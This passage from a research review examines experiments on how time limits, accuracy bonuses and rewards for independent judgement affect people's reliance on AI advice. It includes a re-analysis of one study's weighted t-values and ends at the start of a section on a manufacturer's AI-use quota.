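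Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to test whether their score was a good measure of reliance, and they assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance. They took the higher score under the one-hour limit as evidence that the score works, so the result isn't fully independent evidence for that assumption. They also measured how much work the developers handed over, not how many faults they missed, and a developer with one hour may be right to reuse good code unchanged.

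In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) were mainly interested in the quality of the final work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) They asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot the whole time, some only in the first or last third, and some not at all. The chatbot had access to the documents.

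An essay gained a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a document's trustworthiness. It lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

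People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when the limit was 10 minutes, but people who started without it wrote the best ones when the limit was 30. This reversal is statistically significant overall, although several of the individual gaps are not, including every gap between groups with 30 minutes. For someone very short of time, using the AI at once may be the best way to produce something adequate.

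People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. People with access throughout made only 0.07 more of these arguments with 30 minutes than with 10, while people without the chatbot made 2.1 more. With 30 minutes, those with constant access also remembered the main points of fewer documents (2.0 out of seven, compared with 3.0 for those without the chatbot). An employer who relaxed a deadline might therefore get little extra thought from staff who already had an AI draft.

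A shortage of time also didn't make people borrow more of the chatbot's wording. Among those with access throughout, 64% of those with 10 minutes wrote essays that shared wording with its replies, compared with 85% of those with 30 minutes. Pay can't explain the differences, because everyone earned about $12 an hour and nobody could finish the task early. But the experiment provides little evidence about overreliance on wrong answers. The chatbot never misrepresented the documents in the researchers' tests, so participants probably saw few mistakes that they could have caught.

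### How frequent planted errors affect the results

Researchers need many AI mistakes to measure how people respond to them. Shaw and Nave made their assistant wrong about half the time, as did Haduong and Smith. Few employers would keep a system that was wrong that often. Frequent errors affect the results in two opposing ways.

Experiments that limit people's time with AI make it look more harmful than it would usually be. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, the assistant was set to be wrong on half of the puzzles. Under the time limit, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong, an average of about 42%. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was wrong on one puzzle in 20, they would solve about 68%. People who used the assistant once or never solved 34% under the same limit. The comparison is rough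 because people chose how much to use the AI, but it suggests that hurried people would gain a lot from a good assistant even if they caught almost none of its errors.

Frequent errors can also make people more suspicious, so a worker whose AI is nearly always right may check even less than the participants did. But errors only have this effect if people notice them. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 didn't learn whether their answers were right, and many probably knew that ChatGPT normally handles short puzzles well, so it was reasonable for them to trust it. In Study 3, where participants received immediate feedback and a bonus for right answers, they rejected wrong advice about twice as often.

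The kind of error also matters. The mistakes made by Shaw and Nave's assistant were unusually persuasive because they matched the answer that people tend to think of first. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system instead of inventing mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. These errors were realistic in kind, but probably still more frequent than a hospital would accept.

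### A trial with time limits and penalties

None of these experiments varied how much a wrong answer costs a person working under a time limit. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered trial designed to do this. The researchers planned to recruit 400 people online between September 30 and October 7, 2026. The trial's registry entry, last updated on September 15, lists no results.

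Participants count objects in images, with a fixed time for each image. They do 30 images with AI recommendations available and 30 without. The AI is right two-thirds of the time. One button reveals its answer and another enters that answer automatically, so the researchers can distinguish looking at the advice from using it. Each correct answer earns $0.25, and each wrong answer costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group.

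Accepting every AI recommendation unread would earn an average of 12.5 cents per image with the smallest penalty, 8.3 cents with the middle one and 4.2 cents with the largest. Someone who could count correctly 90% of the time would earn 8.8, 11.7 or 14.6 cents more per image, respectively, by counting for themselves. If people respond to these amounts, those with the largest penalty should count for themselves most often. Chupak and colleagues also plan to ask participants how much they would pay to have the AI for another 30 images, and expect those facing larger penalties to offer more.

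The trial can test whether higher stakes protect accuracy when time is short, but it can't isolate the effect of the time limit because every participant has one. It also may not reproduce the main temptation of piece-rate pay, which is to rush through each item to earn more. If each image has its own time limit, a participant who accepts an answer in two seconds saves effort but can't use the remaining seconds on another paid image.

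## Experiments that pay for correct answers

Several research teams have given people an AI system and compared those who earned a bonus for correct answers with those who earned a flat fee. In some of these experiments the bonus led people to reject more of the AI's mistakes. In others it made almost no difference, and in one it led people to rely on the AI more. The results differ partly because people could find the AI's mistakes by trying harder in some tasks but not in others.

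### Puzzles with a bonus and instant feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people recruited online the same reasoning puzzles as in their experiment with a time limit, and the assistant was again wrong about half the time. They offered 238 of the participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

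| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers on the puzzle without it | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback followed slightly more of the right advice and rejected twice as much of the wrong advice, but they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Accuracy rose most on the one puzzle that each person did without the assistant, by 22 percentage points, compared with 14 when the assistant was available. The bonus and feedback therefore seem to have made people reason more carefully in general, which also helped them notice when the assistant was wrong.

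This experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the money, because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback. A bonus gives people a reason to think before they copy an answer, but feedback shows them that the assistant is often wrong, which could make them more careful even without a bonus. Someone who copied the assistant's answers to three puzzles had about a 7 in 8 chance of learning that at least one was wrong. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback.

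The money alone gave people little reason to think. Excluding the lottery, someone who copied every answer from an assistant that was right half the time would earn an average of 10 cents a puzzle, while someone who solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone would earn about 13 cents. Few people would work through a tricky puzzle for an extra 3 cents, so much of the effect probably came from the feedback, or from a wish to do well once their answers were being scored.

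### Film questions that people could decline to answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied payment on its own. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details the AI model would almost always get wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. Participants could decline to answer.

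Three of their experiments, with about 2,500 people in total, tested the effect of money. Some participants had access to the AI's answers and some did not. In each group, some people earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
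| Study 2: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 2: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 3: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| Study 4: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, and those with money at stake asked for it less often. In Study 3, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for participants with no money at stake. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The share of correct answers still doubled when money was at stake, so people must have overridden the AI more often.

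These gains recovered only about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. The money also did little to restore their willingness to say "I don't know". In Study 4, people with money at stake declined to answer 39% of the questions without the AI but only 7% with it.

Misplaced confidence may explain why. Under this pay scheme, answering is worthwhile only for people who think they are more likely to be right than wrong, so those who trusted the AI's answer had no financial reason to decline. In Study 2, participants with money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 74 out of 100 with the AI and 38 without it. Better pay can lead people to act on their doubts, but participants with the AI had few. Based on the table, those with the AI and money at stake in Study 4 lost an average of about 6.5 cents a question, though they could have avoided any loss by declining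 all six questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. But if many had searched online because of the money, those without the AI should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did not. More likely, some participants already had a fair idea of the answer and trusted their own knowledge more when a mistake would cost them money.

The researchers compare their result with an earlier one from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). In that study, holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow an automated aid's recommendation when other evidence contradicted it. Accountability differs from a bonus because a person who has to answer for her decisions may want a defensible reason for each one as well as a good score. An employer could therefore use accountability where it is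 hard to put a monetary value on individual errors, but it might also encourage staff to follow the AI if that is easier to defend.

### Bonuses that made little difference

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered a much larger bonus for a task closer to office work. They hired people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The raters could search the web, and some also saw the output of an AI fact-checker. The researchers compared results on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of these and 87.7% of the full set.

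Raters normally earned a fixed hourly rate. Those in the bonus groups earned a second hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy, whether raters worked without the AI fact-checker, saw only the search results and quotations it had found, or also saw its reasoning and verdict. Among raters without the AI, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. Among those who saw only the search results and quotations, it was 73.3% with no bonus and 72.4% with one.

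The bonus did not reduce overreliance. On sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than raters working without AI, whether or not both groups had a bonus. Raters with a bonus did take longer over each sentence, and those without AI improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, although this difference was barely statistically significant. The groups with both AI and a bonus also worked a week later than the others, which weakens the comparison.

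Jain and colleagues note that this result differs from that of Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that a larger reward for performance reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues attributed overreliance to people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, much as in Holstein and colleagues' acceptance rule. If that is right, a bonus should help wherever people could catch an error but don't think it worth the effort.

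A smaller bonus also failed to improve checking in a much larger experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that the researchers had prepared but presented as the AI's. The researchers measured performance on the last seven, of which four were wrong. They offered half of the participants £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many wrong figures people accepted.

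Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. An average participant had about a 10% chance of winning, so the bonus had an expected value of about 7.5 pence. But people did respond to a small amount of extra work. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

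Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, presented the bonus as money that people could lose, because people often react more strongly to losses than to gains. As in their experiment with a timer, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Their first experiment compared 40 people on flat pay with 45 on performance pay. The second group judged eight reviews with a $2 bonus that shrank by $0.80 for each mistake, and eight with a $1 bonus that shrank by $0.10 for each mistake.

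Accuracy was 48% under flat pay and 49% under performance pay, about what people would get by guessing. When $0.80 was at stake, people were more likely than those on flat pay to correct a mistake after good advice, but no better at resisting bad advice. When only $0.10 was at stake, they were more likely than those on flat pay to give up a right answer after bad advice. Both effects were tiny. A second experiment, with 76 people, also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Performance pay again left accuracy unchanged, and people with $0.10 at stake were again worse than those on flat pay at resisting bad advice. The paper's subtitle, *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, is more positive than these results justify.

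The larger penalty was also a weaker incentive than it looks. Three mistakes used up the $2 bonus, and further mistakes carried no penalty. Someone guessing at random would make at least three mistakes in eight reviews about 86% of the time. Participants didn't learn which answers were wrong, but anyone who suspected that she was guessing had reason to think she had already lost the bonus.

### When accuracy pay increases reliance

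Managers often hesitate to follow an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) studied whether pay could change this. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices with an algorithm's advice, working for flat pay, for pay based on their own performance, or in a tournament. Compared with flat pay, both performance pay and tournament pay made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. Describing the algorithm as also incorporating human expertise had a similar effect on reliance, especially among people on flat pay.

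Earlier research had found the opposite. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, a seminar summary of the same project, cites experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) in which financial incentives undermined the benefits of using an algorithm. The incentives seemed to encourage people to put in unproductive effort instead of relying on the algorithm.

The acceptance rule can explain all of these results. When a right answer is worth more to someone, the effort of reaching it matters less, so she is more likely to use whichever answer she believes is better. She will rely on the AI less if she had been copying it to save time, and more if she had been ignoring useful advice because considering it took effort. Shaw and Nave's participants changed in both directions, following more right advice and less wrong advice. But if she overrates her own judgement, a bonus can lead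 her to work harder and reject advice that was better than her own answer, as seems to have happened in the older experiments.

Employers should therefore not treat a rise in overrides as evidence that accuracy pay is working. If people on flat pay in Greiner and colleagues' experiment were giving the algorithm too little weight, successful accuracy pay would have reduced overrides.

Beliefs about AI may also matter more than a small bonus. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views missed fewer of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. If the AI had usually been right, the same scepticism could have made them less accurate.

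### Can people find the mistake by trying harder?

The table below compares the five studies that measured how people dealt with wrong advice.

| Study | Task | Largest possible bonus | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers with AI, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | $1.40 and lottery entries | About 50% | 49.6% and 63.3% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details | $0.60 | Almost always | 7–11% and 14–17% |
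| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking | One hour's pay | 39.5% | 73.3% and 72.4% (evidence only) |
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures | £0.75 | 57% | No meaningful change |
| Haduong and Smith | Hotel reviews | $3 | 50% | 48% and 49% |

A bonus can make people try harder, but it improves their answers only if trying harder helps. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles it usually does. Someone tempted to say that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices, get $1.20 instead of $1.10, and see that the answer is wrong, without special knowledge or a second source. In the hotel task, people have little evidence to judge by however long they look, and several of Haduong and Smith's participants admitted to guessing.

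Beck and colleagues found the same contrast within a single task. Participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They could find both kinds of error by looking carefully at the table. But they caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. On another table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A bonus could not have given participants that knowledge in the few minutes the task took.

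The fact-checking experiment lies in between, because raters could look for evidence but might not find it or might misread it. The bonus made them slower without making them more accurate overall. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy by 6 percentage points even without a bonus. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI got right, with no sign of harm on those it got wrong. For this task, making checking easier improved accuracy more than the bonus did. The benefit may not last, because once raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy rose and the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

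Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions look like an exception. Someone who never noticed a uniform's colour can't recall it by trying harder, and in two of the three experiments money did not help people without the AI. It did help people with the AI, because some of them had a better answer in mind than the AI's. Accuracy pay can therefore lead people either to look for a mistake or to use knowledge they would otherwise have set aside.

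The same distinction matters at work. If the AI has misjudged whether a new restaurant will survive, rereading the file may not help a loan officer catch the error. Her bank might gain more by giving her better training or information than by offering her a larger bonus.

### Feedback and the frequency of mistakes

Shaw and Nave's experiment had the largest effect, and it is the only one in the table in which participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Haduong and Smith withheld this information so that it wouldn't change how much people trusted the AI. Feedback may matter more than pay when people wrongly believe the AI is accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants might have declined many more questions if they had seen their first few answers marked wrong.

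Few jobs can provide feedback so quickly, and the feedback would have a different effect if the AI were rarely wrong. If someone copies the assistant's answers to six puzzles and it is wrong only one time in 100, she has about a 6% chance of seeing a mistake. Otherwise she sees copying work every time, so instant feedback could make her less careful. The bonus would also give her almost no reason to check, with so few mistakes to catch.

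All five studies tested accuracy pay under favourable conditions, because the AI was often wrong and there were plenty of mistakes to find. This makes the cases where the bonus failed more telling. The frequency of mistakes can't explain why the studies disagree, however, because Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about as often as Haduong and Smith's.

### The size and design of the bonus

The sums were small, and people might respond differently if a mistake could lose them a promotion. But the size of the payment alone doesn't explain why these studies' results differ. Marcoccia and colleagues changed people's behaviour with 10 cents a question, while Jain and colleagues saw no overall improvement from a bonus worth an hour's pay.

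The design of the incentives may partly explain the results. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, paid for each correct answer, so every puzzle or question mattered equally. Under a threshold or a ranking, people have little reason to try if they expect to miss the target or are sure of reaching it. In Jain and colleagues' study, a fact-checker who rated 36 sentences, about the average in the main groups, would need 29 right answers to earn the bonus. Her chance of earning it would be about 11% if she were right 70% of the time, and about 29% if she were right 75% of the time. Those five extra points of accuracy would be worth almost 11 minutes' pay, a real incentive that she might not notice. Tournament pay succeeded in Greiner and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that rewards based on rank don't always fail.

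Bonus rules vary widely. In the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, bonuses usually depended on performance, most often on accuracy. One study paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of answers right, while another added 5 cents for a correct answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. Only five of the 97 discussed how they told participants about the payment, although a bonus can't motivate people who don't understand it.

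In 36 of the 97 studies, the researchers said why they used pay, mostly to make the experiment more like real life. But only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Among the few that deliberately varied the amount, one found that rewards affected overreliance and another found that they didn't affect trust in the model. Kaur and colleagues point out that these studies also differed in their tasks and in what they measured. So when a bonus has no effect, it is often unclear whether the reward was too weak or the task too hard. Researchers could find out by also offering the bonus to people working without AI, as Jain and colleagues did, and by testing several amounts.

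None of the five studies in the table paid people by volume. Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles however fast they worked, and Jain and colleagues paid raters by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity. A loan officer on a piece rate loses income whenever she stops to check a case, so a bonus that works in an experiment might be too small to change what she does. The studies also paid the same for a right answer whether the person had worked it out or copied it from the AI, so participants could earn part of the bonus without thinking. Holstein and colleagues instead propose rewarding only correct decisions that people make independently.

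## An experiment that paid people for deciding themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposed bonus for independent right answers on 180 people working under time pressure. The bonus sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answers, but whether it improved their accuracy is much less clear.

### How the bonus changes the acceptance rule

Under the acceptance rule, a worker may take an AI answer that is less likely to be right than her own, because deciding for herself costs her λ in time and effort. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ, which she earns only if she decides alone and is right. Deciding alone then gives her an average of

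P_H × (γ + θ) − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting pays the same as before, so it is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

She gets the bonus θ only if her answer is right, which has probability P_H, so her expected bonus is θ × P_H. If θ = λ/P_H, the expected bonus exactly offsets her effort, λ, and the fraction is zero. She then accepts the AI's answer only if it is at least as likely to be right as her own.

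This bonus is about $2.11 (2/0.95) for the loan officer who is right 95% of the time and gives up $2 by deciding a case herself. When γ + β is $10, the bonus raises her threshold from 0.75 to 0.95, so she no longer accepts answers from an AI that is right 85% of the time.

The bank has little room for error in setting the bonus. If it is above about $2.63, the threshold exceeds 1, and the officer would decide every case herself even if she knew the AI was right. The correct bonus also varies from case to case. For example, if an application takes $4 worth of her time and she judges such applications correctly 80% of the time, the correct bonus is $5.

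A bonus of λ/P_H also makes her ignore the value of her own time. She would spend four extra minutes on a case to be a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the AI. That makes sense for a bank only if its mistakes are very expensive. Otherwise, a smaller bonus would be better.

### Distorted photographs and three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues recruited Americans online to identify the objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. Each photograph came with the AI's answer and its confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Participants could accept the answer or solve the image themselves on a second screen that showed the categories. They had five minutes for up to 30 images, so spending longer on one could leave them without time for another.

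The researchers chose ten images on which the AI tended to do better than people, ten on which people tended to do better, and ten on which they did about equally well or badly. The AI was right on half of the 30. Each of the three pay schemes had 60 participants:

| Pay scheme | Right answer accepted from the AI | Own right answer, AI confidence below 50% | Own right answer, AI confidence 50% or more |
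|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | £0.06 | £0.06 | £0.06 |
| Bonus on every image | £0.03 | £0.06 | £0.06 |
| Targeted bonus | £0.03 | £0.09 | £0.03 |

Participants could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed £1 under every scheme. To keep the maximum equal, the researchers halved the pay for accepted answers in both bonus groups. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding independent answers from the effect of paying less for accepted ones.

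| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right answers where they do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
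| "Own" answers that matched the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

People without a bonus already used the AI quite selectively, perhaps because they could see its confidence. They accepted 73% of its answers on images where it did better than people, and 22% where it did worse. In the group offered the targeted bonus, these figures fell to 52% and 13%, so people also rejected more of the AI's good advice. That group accepted 10% of answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't.

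The targeted bonus also slowed people down. People with the targeted bonus got about 15.4 images right each, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image (images completed multiplied by accuracy). An employer with a long queue might prefer either of the other schemes, although people with the targeted bonus made the fewest mistakes.

The bonus on every image was probably too large. Holstein and colleagues set it so that accepting everything and solving everything would pay the same. They assumed that someone who solved every image would take 20 seconds on each, finish 15, get half of them right and earn 45p. Someone who accepted all 30 answers would also earn 45p. But people in this group accepted very few of the AI's answers and spent an average of only 11 seconds per image. At that speed, someone who solved every image and got half right would earn about 80p, so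 it is unsurprising that they accepted so few.

### Copying the AI's answer to earn the bonus

People may have been so fast partly because they copied the AI's answer. It was on the first screen, so a participant could choose to solve the image herself, enter that answer, and get the bonus if it was right.

The formula for θ leaves this option out. If the loan officer can enter the AI's recommendation as her own decision at no cost, a bonus of $2.11 makes copying worth an average of $1.79 more than accepting openly. Deciding honestly beats copying only when the AI's accuracy is below

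P_H − λ/(γ + β + θ)

In her case this is 0.95 − 2/12.11, or about 0.78. The threshold was 0.75 without a bonus, so the bonus would hardly change which cases she thinks about. However, the bank's records would show her making every decision herself.

With a bonus on every image, 45.4% of "own" answers matched the AI's, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Holstein and colleagues interpret the difference as gaming, and some participants admitted it. One wrote that, even if the AI was correct, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive ...".

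But matching answers don't prove copying. Without a bonus, people who agree with the AI can accept its answer, so they mostly enter their own when they disagree. A bonus gives them a reason to enter their own answer even when they agree. Another participant took the bonus "If I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up", which sounds more like using judgement than avoiding it.

The images on which the AI did better than people give stronger evidence of copying. If the AI was right on all ten, as the selection suggests, the reported averages imply that people were right on about 30% of the answers they entered themselves when they had no bonus, and about 77% when they had a bonus on every image. These images were hard for people, so many participants must have used the AI's suggestion. Some may have looked at the photograph again with that suggestion in mind and honestly agreed, but the records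 don't show who did this and who copied without looking.

Under the targeted bonus, a correct copied answer earned 9p instead of 3p on the images that carried a bonus, although Holstein and colleagues say that copying brought no advantage. But the AI was unsure on those images, so its answers were less worth copying. The exact amount of copying is uncertain. A preprint gives 38.2% for the group with a bonus on every image and 27.2% for the targeted-bonus group, with almost the same test results.

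### Why the accuracy results don't hold up

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the bonus on every image harmed it. Both differences are about one percentage point. The paper nevertheless reports them as highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04 for the improvement. (A t-value compares a difference with the amount of chance variation expected in it, and researchers usually want at least about 2.)

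The size of the difference relative to the spread between people, known as Cohen's d, was only 0.09. For two equal groups of n people, an ordinary test gives

t = d × √(n/2)

With 60 people per group, that is about 0.5. A t-value of 5.04 would need about 6,700 people per group.

The weights described in the paper's appendix probably explain the gap. Some participants completed fewer images than others, which makes their averages less reliable, so the researchers gave each participant a weight of

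images completed ÷ (p × (1 − p))

where p is the person's share of right answers, or of accepted answers when the researchers analysed reliance. Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, close to the 6,700 people that the reported t-value would require. The software therefore seems to have counted each participant as more than 100 people.

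*Weights in statistics* (2020) warns about this kind of mistake. Only the relative sizes of precision weights matter, so multiplying them all by ten should leave the margin of error unchanged. But software treats a frequency weight of ten as ten identical observations, which makes the margin of error much smaller. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/wttest* therefore tells users of the statistics program SPSS to rescale weights so that they add up to the sample size.

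Recalculating the t-values from the reported d gives very different results:

| Difference from the group with no bonus | Cohen's d | Reported t | t with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reliance, bonus on every image | 1.59 | 133.5 | 8.7 |
| Lower reliance, targeted bonus | 1.34 | 97.1 | 7.3 |
| More "own" answers matching the AI's, bonus on every image | 1.68 | 42.8 | 9.2 |
| Higher accuracy where people do better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
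| Higher accuracy overall, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Lower accuracy overall, bonus on every image | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

The fall in reliance and the rise in matching answers are clearly distinguishable from chance, but neither overall change in accuracy is. The rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on the images where people do better is the most interesting result for an employer, because independent judgement is most useful there. It may be real, but testing reliably for an effect that size would require about 250 people per group.

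Because the weights depend on the result being measured, they also distort the averages. Suppose two people each complete 25 images, and one accepts half of the AI's answers while the other accepts 4%. The simple average is 27%. The formula gives the second person more than six times as much weight, which lowers the average to about 10%. *Exploring consequences of simulation design for apparent performance of methods of meta-analysis* describes a similar bias when researchers combine the results of several studies. Holstein and colleagues capped the most extreme weights, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

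The reliance figures show signs of this distortion. The acceptance rates on the three sets of ten images average 33% for the targeted bonus, compared with the reported 19.9%. They average 21% for the bonus on every image, compared with 13.0%, and 48% for no bonus, close to the reported 50.5%. The fall in reliance is therefore probably smaller than reported, especially for the targeted bonus. Even so, a fall from 48% to 33% would give a t-value of about 3.6 if the spread between people was as large as the reported d implies.

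The same check on accuracy gives 68% for the targeted bonus and 64% for no bonus, a gain of four points instead of one. This would still fall slightly short of significance, but the weights may have hidden a benefit as well as exaggerated the evidence for it. An unweighted analysis of the individual results would give a clearer answer.

An unweighted comparison found statistically significant differences among the three groups in the number of images completed, mainly because people with the targeted bonus completed fewer than those with a bonus on every image. People with the targeted bonus also reported slightly more mental effort than those without a bonus. Holstein and colleagues attribute about 26% of the slowdown to this effort, but the margin of error runs from −154% to 225%, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

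### What an employer would need to copy the scheme

A bank that wanted to use the targeted bonus would need an AI whose confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence using images with known answers. A bank could do the same with old loans, but would have to repeat the adjustment as its applicants changed.

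Even calibrated confidence only shows where the AI is weak, and the officer may be no better in those cases. Neither people nor the AI usually did well on about five of the 30 images, so a bonus for independent effort there would mostly be wasted. The bonus also gives the officer no extra reason to look for mistakes when the AI is confident. If the AI is 99% confident about an application with forged bank statements, she might even take the missing bonus as a sign that she needn't open them.

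The bank would also need to know who really made each decision. It can't tell this from a log of clicks, as the copying in the experiment shows. The bank could hide the AI's answer until the officer has entered her own, but doing this for every application would lose most of the time the AI saves. Hiding it only on applications that carry a bonus would lose less time, but officers could still paste those applications into another chatbot.

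This matters more as AI improves and ordinary accuracy pay becomes more expensive. In theory, a bonus of λ/P_H avoids that expense because it doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. But if the bank can't tell an independent answer from a copied one, it is paying for accuracy again, and copying becomes more profitable as the AI improves.

Finally, the bank has to know the right answer, because a bonus for independence alone would reward careless overrides. Holstein and colleagues had the correct label for every photograph, but a bank could pay the bonus only on old cases with known outcomes or on planted-error checks. If those made up one application in 20, the $2.11 bonus would have to rise to about $42 to be worth the same on average.

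Some employers could instead reward a quality that copying tends to reduce. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials in which people did creative writing with an AI. People rewarded for originality relative to their peers produced more varied writing as a group than those rewarded for quality alone. They still used the AI but included less of its text word for word. An employer could reward originality without knowing who wrote which sentence, because text copied from the same AI is likely to resemble what colleagues submit. Such a reward could suit advertising or product design, where many different answers can be good, but a loan officer who tried to be original would only make more mistakes.

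## Company records: when AI use itself became a target

Holstein and colleagues' bonus paid people for answering without the AI. In 2025 and 2026, many employers did the opposite and set AI-use targets. News reports describe employees at several American technology companies giving AI pointless work to raise their usage figures, but the reports can't show how common this was. The best measurements come from a Chinese manufacturer that kept the full text of every query.

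### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company with about 9,000 workers. On March 1, 2025, the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees, such as salespeople and engineers, an AI assistant trained on its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But by the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

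On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered all 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and anyone who missed it repeatedly would be fined RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June.

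The company imposed the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, and some employees would have tried the new tool anyway. But twice as many employees first tried the tool in April as in March, when it was newest, so the quota probably caused much of the increase.

The other 41% had still never sent a query, perhaps because the fine was too small. At a minute each, 200 queries take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or about 2% of a 160-hour month. An employee who valued her time at her rate of pay would have lost about as much by sending the queries as by paying the fine.

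### How employees filled the quota

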